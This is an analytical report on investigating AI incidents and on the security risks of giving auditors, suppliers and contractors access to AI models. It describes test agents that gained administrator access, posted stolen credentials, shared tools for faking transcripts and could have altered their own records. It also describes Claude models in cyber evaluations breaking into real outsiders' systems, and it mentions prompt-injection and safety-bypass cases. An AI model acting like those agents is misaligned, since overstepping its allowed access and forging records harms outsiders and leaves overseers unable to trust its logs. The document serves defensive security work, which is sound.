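The flight recorder is harder to copy. Aircraft recorders follow common standards and can survive a crash, whereas OpenAI's transcripts lost some activity whenever an agent's working environment reset. The agents could also have altered their own records, which an aircraft can't do. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the agents' messages for the inquiry, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages significantly but can't exclude it. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical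 infrastructure. That would be a necessary step towards a trustworthy recorder.

An unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers, and investigators can't rerun it without the developer's software and help. Crash investigators, by contrast, can often examine other aircraft of the same type. A duty to report accidents would also achieve less for AI than in aviation, because a plane crash is hard to overlook, while Anthropic took until August to find its January incident.

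### What incident records expose

Investigators need complete records of a break-in, which include what the intruder took. The OpenAI agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board, along with private database records and code. They also shared ready-made tools for faking transcripts, with instructions. Hugging Face has cancelled the credentials, but the private data is still sensitive. The team also needed special permission from OpenAI to use Sol without its filters against hacking, which had obstructed the analysis.

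Those agents were taking a test, so their transcripts contained no customer conversations. Investigating an incident in a public product could involve reading the messages and documents of thousands of people who never agreed to it.

Whoever holds such records also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping the records on the company's premises, as OpenAI did, reduces the number of places they can be stolen from, but it also makes investigators depend on the company for data and time.

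Masking the secrets may be a better compromise. If a label such as "credential 7" replaces a stolen password everywhere it occurs, an investigator can still trace who found the password, who used it and when. Attack code is harder to mask, because the investigator may need to know whether it would have worked. The company also shouldn't be the only one to decide what to mask, since it could hide evidence against itself. It could keep a sealed original and give investigators a hash of the file, so that a later inquiry with permission to open the original could check that nobody had changed it.

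## How access given to auditors can be stolen or misused

The thieves who stole METR's access key in March 2026 gained access to models that anyone can pay to use. A key to an unreleased model, or to a server that holds its weights, would be worth far more. In a report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues describe what could go wrong when AI companies give outside evaluators that kind of access.

The report draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and cybersecurity. Google, which supported the project, has an interest in how much access outsiders get. So do the evaluators who took part, who generally want more access. The report covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and only private evaluators and independent researchers, not regulators or police.

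### Seven risks

A thief can steal a working copy of a model by copying its weights or by distilling it, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by sending them automated queries, which didn't require breaking in.

In capability reconstruction, the thief takes the know-how for building a similar model, such as training methods, but not the model itself. Hurel and colleagues cite the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole documents about the company's AI supercomputers.

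Model manipulation means altering a model so that it no longer behaves as its developer intended, for instance by adding a backdoor. The creator of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have further trained an openly available model on material about malware. A safety bypass uses a carefully written input to get around a model's protections without changing the model. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data.

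A model can be exposed by accident, without an attacker. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute this to human and technical errors, but someone with a copy presumably chose to post it, so it could also count as misuse by a recipient.

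The last two risks, credential compromise and access persistence, make all the others worse. In credential compromise, an attacker obtains an evaluator's password or key, much as thieves in 2025 stole login tokens for a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to reach its customers' data. In access persistence, access outlasts the authorised period. The example for this risk, a contractor's folder of instructions for training Anthropic's models that was open to anyone, is the weakest because it is closer to accidental exposure. An evaluator's test account that still works six months after the test would be a better example.

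Of these seven cases, only LLaMA involved outsiders who received special access to study a model. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples aren't necessarily specific to outside evaluations. The cases are good evidence that each kind of harm can happen, but little evidence of how often audits cause it.

### Which access helps which attack

Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate combinations of these risks and types of access. A high rating means the access is a main means of carrying out the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings below leave out access to a system's settings.

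| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
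| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals as the most dangerous overall and read access as high risk for theft. They rate access to computing infrastructure as high risk for stolen credentials, because those credentials are valuable targets, and for persistence, because they consider access at this level the hardest to detect and revoke.

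A dash in the matrix means that the combination has no rating, not that the access is safe. For example, the report elsewhere links tool access to stolen credentials, but the matrix has a dash for that combination.

These ratings are expert judgments, not measured frequencies, and their definitions don't cover how likely anyone is to attempt an attack or how much damage it would do. The table rates both a stolen password and a stolen copy of the weights as "high", although a company can cancel the password in minutes and has no way to recall the weights. A developer who mainly fears permanent loss could therefore reasonably worry more about read access than write access, despite the overall ranking.

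The ratings also don't distinguish between write access to the copy of the model that serves the public and write access to an isolated test copy. Most audits that involve fine-tuning need write access only to the test copy.

The ratings also include risk that already exists through public access. Access to answers rates high for safety bypass, but any customer can try to trick a chatbot. An auditor adds very little to that risk when using the same model with the same filters, but much more when able to switch the filters off.

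Hurel and colleagues argue persuasively that low ratings do not justify less caution, because attackers can combine several kinds of access. An intruder with an evaluator's stolen password might find only a test plan, learn from it who runs the servers, and send that person a convincing phishing email.

### Four sources of harm

The seven categories describe what happens to the model or its secrets. To choose a defence, a company also needs to know who might cause the harm, because a measure that stops an outsider from stealing access may not stop someone from misusing access they were given.

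A dishonest auditor already has permission to be in the system, so passwords and encryption do little to prevent misuse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses requests. The company can screen auditors beforehand, limit what each one can access, and record what they do.

Even if a system blocks downloads, an auditor could still photograph the screen. Prosecutors allege that a former Google engineer and her husband photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*. Google had already detected suspicious activity and revoked her access, but the couple allegedly still had files on their own devices. The accused were employees, not auditors, and no court has yet tested these claims.

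Screening doesn't help when an honest auditor gets hacked. Security then depends on how well the auditor's computers and passwords are protected, how soon the credentials expire, and whether anyone notices unusual activity on an account.

Access can leak through an honest mistake, which may not involve an attacker at first. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a key accidentally posted in public and a shared test environment that shows one project's data to another. Threatening severe penalties might make people slower to report such mistakes. It would be more useful to make keys expire quickly and to build systems in which a careless click can't publish anything important.

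The remaining danger is that the company or state behind an audit uses the access for surveillance or advantage, even if the individual auditors are honest and their computers secure. A government that tests models for weaknesses could pass what it finds to its own hackers, or use access to users' conversations to look for dissidents. According to the US Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two Twitter employees gave Saudi officials non-public information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. The case involved corrupt employees rather than auditors, but it suggests why a state might want audit access.

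The best protection here is to keep the data out of the auditor's access. METR can't pass on Anthropic's customer conversations because its agreement doesn't let it see them. If an audit does need such data, the auditor's legal duties and independence from the state matter more than its password security. Hurel and colleagues' matrix offers little guidance on this because their study excluded government access.

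Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who review several AI companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. The company that receives it could gain an advantage.

### Evaluating a model from a distance

Tlaie and Farrell examine what could go wrong when an evaluator works remotely. They rate each threat by the attacker's capacity, from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the best-resourced state operations), and by intent, from I1 (harm that needs no motive) to I5 (harm that needs a highly motivated attacker).

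| Threat | Capacity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accidentally publishes an access key | OC1 | I1 |
| A contractor with a grudge sabotages the evaluation | OC1 | I5 |
| An attacker tricks an evaluator into revealing a password | OC2 | I4 |
| An evaluator stores credentials carelessly | OC3 | I2 |
| A well-resourced group exploits a known flaw that nobody has fixed | OC4 | I4 |
| A state breaks in through a previously unknown flaw | OC5 | I5 |

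These positions are also judgments, and some are debatable. Careless storage of a password, for instance, hardly requires the capacity of a criminal organisation, which is roughly what OC3 means. But separating the scales is useful because it shows how little capacity an insider needs. The contractor with a grudge has no special skills or budget and is dangerous because the company has already given that person access. A company that prepared only for foreign intelligence services could miss this threat.

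Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, where the company keeps control of the weights and training data. They think compulsory visits by foreign inspectors are not yet feasible, because governments would see them as a threat to sovereignty and a cover for espionage. In the meantime, they recommend voluntary visits. The teams that began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 are close to this recommendation, although those evaluators aren't foreign inspectors.

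Working on site protects files better than it protects conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Police arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting private speech. According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, prosecutors say his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting with a foreign government. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

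*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, the device captured conversations, which controls on those files could not have prevented. An embedded evaluator with an office and a visitor's freedom to walk around would have similar opportunities to record conversations.

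### How much risk do audits add?

The case for caution about giving auditors access has three premises. First, giving more people access gives attackers more ways to get in. Second, auditors are less well defended than the companies they audit, so a sensible attacker would target the auditor first. Third, what attackers could steal is so valuable that capable ones will make the effort.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, prosecutors at Ding's trial said their experts had testified that the stolen documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. Google had spent more than ten years on that work. Anyone with access to material this valuable is a target, whether they are an auditor or an engineer.

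Auditors are plausibly easier to attack than AI companies, since many are small organisations and AI companies can afford large security teams, but Hurel and colleagues provide no measurements comparing the two. Any difference matters less when auditors work on the developer's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, because an attacker then has to get past the developer's defences. It still matters for remote evaluations and for any notes that leave the building.

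Defenders of audits reply that many employees already have comparable access, and that some of them steal. The clearest case is Ding, a former Google engineer. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded them to a personal computer.

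In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

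Ding's case is evidence that AI companies already face a serious risk from insiders, so auditors would not be introducing a new one. But Ding was a trusted employee, and the threat of legal punishment didn't prevent the theft. Auditors bound by contracts and confidentiality agreements might not be any more reliable. A sentence of less than a year also seems a weak deterrent, given what the documents were worth.

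Whether employees have comparable access depends on the secret. Ding's defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case. The defence had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing that Google hadn't protected the documents well enough for them to count as trade secrets. If the figure is anywhere near right, a few auditors would have barely increased the number of people with access. Far fewer people may be able to copy a model's weights.

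Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 employees can open a set of documents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Adding six equally trustworthy auditors raises it to about 9.6%, and adding six who are ten times as likely to leak raises it to about 10.1%. Now suppose that only 20 employees can copy the weights, and each has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak starts at about 0.2%, and adding the six riskier auditors raises it to about 0.8%, which is still small but four times as high.

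The reply about employees is therefore strong for widely shared documents but weak for closely guarded weights. It may also get weaker as companies tighten their rules for staff, because if fewer employees can see a secret, each auditor who can see it accounts for a larger share of the risk. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, says in Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* that the company's open environments "will become more constrained".

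The calculation also treats each person as a separate risk, but a single break-in at an evaluator could expose the secrets of several developers. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker who wanted both companies' secrets might find it easier to attack METR than to attack each company.

The other main reply is that most audits don't need a copy of the weights. This is probably the best reply, because it rules out the worst outcome, theft of the auditor's copy, rather than disputing how likely it is. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit in detecting lies, and Charnock and colleagues note that an interface can allow some white-box analysis without giving auditors the parameters. LLaMA's weights leaked after Meta gave copies to outside researchers.

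Limiting auditors to an interface doesn't remove all of the risk, because the interface can have flaws and auditors produce sensitive material themselves. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safety filters is dangerous even if the auditor who wrote it never saw the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for test data and results.

Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely and suggest that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the risks, partly because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access on terms they chose. A company that allows a week of questions may not judge months of white-box access worth the risk.

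Current evidence suggests that auditors who work through a restricted interface or on company machines probably add little to the risk a developer already faces from its own staff. Sending auditors copies of the weights could add substantially more risk. Nobody has the data to estimate either increase reliably.

Better data would start with a count of audits that records what access each one involved, how long it lasted, and any leaks, break-ins or near misses. Counts of thefts alone aren't enough. Mint, citing the data provider Lex Machina, reports around 1,500 new federal trade secret cases in the United States in 2025, up 20% on the year before, but that figure isn't specific to AI and doesn't show how many people had access to the secrets. None of the people accused in the Google and OpenAI cases was an auditor, but this is weak evidence that auditors pose less risk, because employees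 far outnumber them.

Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and developers to collect such data and use it to correct their ratings. The data would take a while to become informative. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years. If 1 in 10 assessments led to a leak, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing no leaks in 30 assessments, so even a perfect record would barely rule out a rate that high. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 with similar confidence would take about 300 clean assessments. A clean record is also reassuring only if somebody would have noticed a leak, which is far from certain given that Ding uploaded files unnoticed for most of a year.

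Two other measurements would give quicker answers. Companies could count how many of their own staff have access to each item an auditor requests, which would show whether the comparison with employees holds for that audit. They could also hire the same team of security testers to try to break into both the developer and the evaluator, and see which it breaches first.

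## Access that suppliers and contractors keep

Unlike most auditors, a supplier often keeps access to a customer's systems for as long as the customer uses its product. Security researchers have compared this kind of access to a key under a doormat, which a burglar can find as easily as a friend can. The comparison comes from a dispute about encryption, not AI, and it combines several claims, some of which fit AI systems better than others.

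### The master-key argument

Suppose a software company keeps an account on each customer's servers to fix faults, and logs in about twice a year. The account works all year, so an intruder can use it on any day. The risk therefore depends more on how long the account stays active than on how often the company uses it.

A valid password also works for anyone who has it, because the server checks only whether the password is correct. The supplier can add checks, such as a code sent to the engineer's phone, that stop many thieves. But someone who has taken over the engineer's computer can often wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open session.

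If a supplier uses the same password for 500 customers, an attacker who steals it can enter all 500 systems. Separate passwords limit the damage from one stolen password, but the supplier's engineers need to look them up somewhere, and an attacker who breaks into that store gets all 500.

Finally, misuse may go undetected because customers expect the supplier to log in. An administrator who notices the supplier's account copying a large file at 2 a.m. may assume it is maintenance. An intruder with enough access can also delete the log entries that show the intrusion.

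The claim about unused access is true of any standing account. The other risks depend on how the supplier designs and guards its access, so a careful supplier can reduce them a good deal.

### Encryption and wiretaps

In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while leaving the authorities a way to read them. A trusted third party would have held copies of the keys and released them to the police when the law allowed. The government abandoned the plan after internet companies objected to the cost and the risk.

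The idea returned two decades later, when political leaders in the United States and Britain called for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats*. Many of them had studied key storage in 1997 and found that nobody could yet build it at the required scale. Neumann (2015) summarizes the group's objections in a column of the same name.

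Online services increasingly delete each decryption key right after using it, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Guaranteed access for the police would reverse this practice. It would also add complicated features to products from hundreds of thousands of developers, and these features would be harder to test because the police would use them in secret. The stored keys would attract attackers. Neumann points out that Chinese agents had already broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own people the US government was watching.

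Engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders. Neumann argues that the police wanted access too quickly for either method to be practical.

In Greece, intruders had already used a system meant for the police. According to IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry*, they tapped phones on Vodafone's Greek network from just before the Athens Olympics in August 2004 until March 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) lists the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, military leaders, activists and journalists among the targets.

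The intruders had planted software on four telephone exchanges made by the Swedish company Ericsson, which had preinstalled parts of a wiretapping function for lawful use. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that phone companies had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the equipment and passwords to activate the function. Vodafone had not paid, but the intruders used the dormant function anyway.

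They also kept their activity out of the logs. Vodafone discovered the taps only after it asked Ericsson about text messages that weren't arriving. According to The Register (2007), Vodafone then erased log data and removed the rogue software instead of monitoring it, which made it harder for investigators to identify who was responsible. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million.

In a similar case in the United States in 2024, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and, among other things, copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders.

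Spinellis, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the security researcher Matt Blaze saw the Greek case as evidence that wiretapping systems become attractive targets. That seems right, but the case is weaker evidence about stolen credentials, because the intruders relied mainly on a function already present on the exchanges rather than on a password taken from Ericsson.

### How far the argument applies to audits

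An auditor doesn't need secrecy and can usually wait a day for access, unlike the police, who want to be able to tap any phone quickly and in secret. An AI company can therefore create an account on Monday, have the auditor use it in the company's office with an engineer present, and delete it on Friday. A thief would have five days to use that account, compared with a year for a typical supplier's account.

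The practical objections are weaker too. An AI company can keep an auditor's key offline until the visit, or require two people to release it, without ruining the audit. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so their engineers could test a small number of audit interfaces thoroughly, which nobody could do for the hundreds of thousands of developers in the encryption debate.

But the comparison is much stronger when audit access is permanent. An evaluator with a year-round remote login to several AI companies is in nearly the same position as a supplier with 500 customers. A law that required every AI company to give a government constant remote access would recreate most of the problems Neumann describes, including the question of which governments qualify. Neumann asks whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China would have to give the Chinese police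 access. If an AI company gave one government a permanent login, other governments would ask for one too.

Keeping an auditor's visit short also protects less against theft than against surveillance. Removing a wiretap ends the surveillance, but a company can't recall stolen model weights, and five days may be more than enough time to steal them if the auditor's account can copy them.

The argument usually applies in full to suppliers and contractors. Their access can last for years, they often work remotely, and the customer may not know which of the supplier's employees is logging in.

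### Sharing a key

Suppose 20 people at a supplier each hold a key that opens a customer's system, and each has a 2% chance of losing control of their key in a given year. The chance that nobody loses control of a key is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one loss is about 33%.

Now suppose that access requires any two of the 20 people to act together. A thief with one key can't get in, so the supplier can also tolerate a year in which exactly one person loses a key. The chance of such a year is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 27%. This leaves about a 6% chance that two or more people lose their keys.

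The supplier could get almost the same result by giving full keys to only three people, since 1 − 0.98³ is also about 6%. If any two of those three had to act together, the risk would drop to about 0.1%, but nobody could get in when two of them were away at the same time.

The 6% also counts years in which one person loses a key in January and another in November. If the supplier replaced every lost key within a month, a thief would have to get both within a month of each other, and the chance would fall to about 1%, but the supplier would have to notice every loss.

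These calculations assume that each person's loss is independent of the others', so they understate the risk. The 2% covers separate mishaps, such as losing a laptop or falling for a fake email, but people at the same supplier also tend to share an email system, an office and a password store. If there is an additional 3% chance each year that someone breaks into the store and takes all the keys, the chance of at least one loss rises from 33% to about 35%. The chance of losing two or more rises from 6% to nearly 9%, and a rule that requires two people doesn't help when a single break-in yields both keys.

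Thieves also adapt. Someone who has stolen one key and needs a second can write to a colleague from the first victim's email account.

However, the 33% is too high if the 2% already counts break-ins at the shared store, because many of the losses would then happen in the same year.

### The Drift thefts

The software company Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers connected Drift to their accounts on other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. For each connection, Salesloft held a token, a string of characters that lets a program use an account on another service without entering the password each time.

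McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. From about 8 to 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

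All four parts of the master-key argument apply here. The tokens worked whether or not anyone was using Drift, and for the thieves as well as for Salesloft. A break-in at one supplier threatened hundreds of its customers. At least five weeks passed between the intruders' last known access to the development platform and the August thefts, and cancelling the tokens during that time would have prevented the thefts.

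The customers could have lost their data even with strong passwords and careful staff. After the theft, Google Threat Intelligence Group advised them to review every service connected to Drift, replace the credentials for those services and look for signs of unauthorised access. A customer that already had a list of these connections would have known much sooner what to check.

### Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

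In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give only about 40 companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and Anthropic wanted those companies to strengthen their defences before a wider release. A few people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

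Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was online. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that AI companies use in training their models.

The group could use the model, but no report suggests that anyone copied its weights. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, in Tom's Hardware, says the group asked the model for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly still had access when the story appeared. In a statement reported by The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence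 that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

Even if that is correct, it is only partly reassuring. Anthropic was trying to control who could use Mythos, and people without permission were using it from inside the contractor's environment. They seem to have done no harm, but Anthropic was relying on their restraint.

Tom's Hardware reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that another group had compromised. The hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including personal information about the people Mercor recruits. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

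According to published accounts, the group got in through the contractor's access, and the Mercor data helped them find the model. Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was, since knowing where a model is shouldn't be enough to use it. If the contractor's access had covered only what the job required, the group would have been refused even after guessing the model's location correctly. Hurel and colleagues include this limit, known as least privilege, among the security principles for outside evaluators, and it applies equally to contractors.

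David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Small individual risks do add up across that many people. But the leak reportedly came through a contractor, not one of the 40 companies, so a shorter list of companies might not have prevented it. Lindner's claim that China must already have the model if a random forum could get it is speculation, since the forum had a member with inside access.

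### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, The Washington Post reported that the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Its AI agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026) reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages within 12 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) adds that some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models.

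Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and obtained contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said nobody had reached the model's weights, the source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

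The 12 hours don't include several days in which Cathedral's human researchers tried and failed to get in, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic says Cathedral gave up on Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's. This makes the feat a little less impressive, but it supports the case against relying on suppliers, because the supplier's software was apparently the easier way in.

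The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic runs a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and it says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, sells security services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Post therefore asked Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the findings. He concluded that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

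Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who doubted that six METR employees could audit Anthropic, says a company's security can be no better than its weakest supplier's. The case doesn't quite support this. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a weak supplier exposed the salaries but not the weights, so separating the systems limited the damage. Krell's rule better describes a company that lets every supplier's software connect to all of its systems.

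Infobae describes each AI lab as two companies, one that builds the model behind heavy security and one that pays salaries and sells licences using ordinary business software. It argues that recent intruders all came in through the second company and never got near a model. But in one of its own examples, from July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached OpenAI's internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI. Internal code belongs to the company that builds the models, so the separation between the two may be incomplete.

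OpenAI's outside assessors can't read its Slack, partly to protect confidential information. At Anthropic, intruders read some of the same kind of material through ordinary business software. An AI company that withholds such records from auditors for security reasons should be able to show that its suppliers can't access them either.

### When the customer owns the machines

Hospitals, banks and government departments sometimes run an AI model on their own servers so that sensitive data stays on site. This keeps patients' records or account details away from the company that trained the model, but other suppliers may still have access.

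The maker of the servers may have a remote login for repairs. The company that sells the serving software may install updates automatically, and a monitoring program may send reports to its developer. The chip maker can sign new firmware. Some of these suppliers could read the questions staff ask the model, and some could change the software that answers them. If the hospital has trained the model further on its own records, a supplier who can copy the weights may also get some of the information in those records.

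A customer can start by listing every supplier that has access, what each one can read or change, and when its access ends. Access with no end date is common, and customers can often change this by having suppliers ask for approval each time they need access.

Suppose a hospital's AI server develops a fault. The supplier sends a request that names the engineer, the machine, the purpose and the time needed. Someone at the hospital checks that the fault is real and approves the request. The hospital's system then creates a login that works only on that machine and expires after four hours, and the system records what the engineer does.

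This arrangement leaves no permanent login for a thief to find. Someone who breaks into the supplier can't enter all of its customers' systems at once, because each customer would have to agree. The thief could still send a convincing request, but a hospital that knows its server is working has good reason to refuse.

Requiring the hospital's approval is a form of the two-key rule, with one key held outside the supplier. This is better than keeping a second key in the same office, because the supplier and the hospital don't share an email system or a password store. If an attacker has a 33% chance of getting a supplier's key in a year and a 5% chance of getting or faking the hospital's approval, the chance of both is about 1.7%, provided the two are independent. They are never completely independent, but they are probably closer to it than two keys held by colleagues.

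It also makes misuse easier to detect. In the Greek case, one part of the wiretapping system was meant to hold the authorised requests and another the active taps. Granneman's *How the Greek cell phone network was compromised* quotes the IEEE Spectrum article as saying that a tap without a matching request was a good sign that something was wrong. A hospital can compare its approvals with its login records in the same way, as long as it keeps both where the supplier can't edit them.

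There are good objections to requiring a customer's approval each time a vendor needs access. A server may fail at 3 a.m., when nobody is available to approve a repair. Staff who receive 30 requests a week may start approving them without reading them, and a small clinic may not have anyone who can judge whether a request makes sense. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, which asks for customer approval in some of the company's cloud services, makes exceptions for emergencies and legal demands.

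An emergency exception is reasonable if the supplier must tell the customer immediately and explain the access afterwards. Otherwise, a thief could claim that any access was an emergency. Customers can also reduce the number of approval requests by approving routine reports, such as temperatures and error counts, in advance and requiring individual approval only for access that reads private data or changes the system.

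Updates are harder to deal with, because a supplier can change a machine through an update without logging in. A customer could approve each update separately, but few customers can tell what an update does, and taking three weeks to decide may leave a known flaw open for that long. It is usually better to accept urgent security fixes quickly, test them on one machine first and keep the previous version ready. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's systems could still send a malicious update, but testing may limit the damage to one machine if it reveals the problem.

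## Testing models with their safeguards removed

Evaluators often ask an AI company to switch off a model's safeguards before a test, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 hacking tasks, and the model solves 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Without the refusals, it might solve anywhere from 30 to 80. A company that assumed 30 was the limit might release the model with weak filters, and anyone who got past them could use it to complete many more hacking tasks than the test suggested.

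Testing the safeguards themselves is a separate task that requires leaving them on. In May 2025, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began trying to break the safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's products.

### Three ways to remove them

The mildest method is to turn off the filters around the model. The model itself doesn't change, so it may still refuse because of its training, and the company can turn the filters back on at any time. Testing this way shows roughly what a user could do after getting past the filters.

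A company can also provide a "helpful-only" version, which it never trained to refuse. Testing this version gives a cleaner measurement of what the model can do. But the version is a separate set of weights that the company has to guard, and it will help anyone who gets access to it.

The third method is to fine-tune the finished model to remove its refusals, as someone who had stolen or downloaded the weights might do. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before publishing its weights, to find out whether a malicious user could make the model dangerous in biology or hacking. The work took so many resources that OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the tests. The assessors could suggest improvements, but they had no measurements of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

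### The exercises at Irregular

In 2026, testers gave models a hacking task, tools and many hours to work, with the filters off. The models broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the test. Nobody stole a password, no auditor misused anything, and none of the seven risks that Hurel and colleagues list quite covers what went wrong.

The first cases are the Claude incidents that Anthropic later asked METR to review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three of them. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, had built the evaluations, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

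Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. It later found a seventh, the January incident. The filters were off in all seven runs, but the three models in the July disclosure still had their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions.

| Model | Runs | Consequences | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | Used up its computing allowance |
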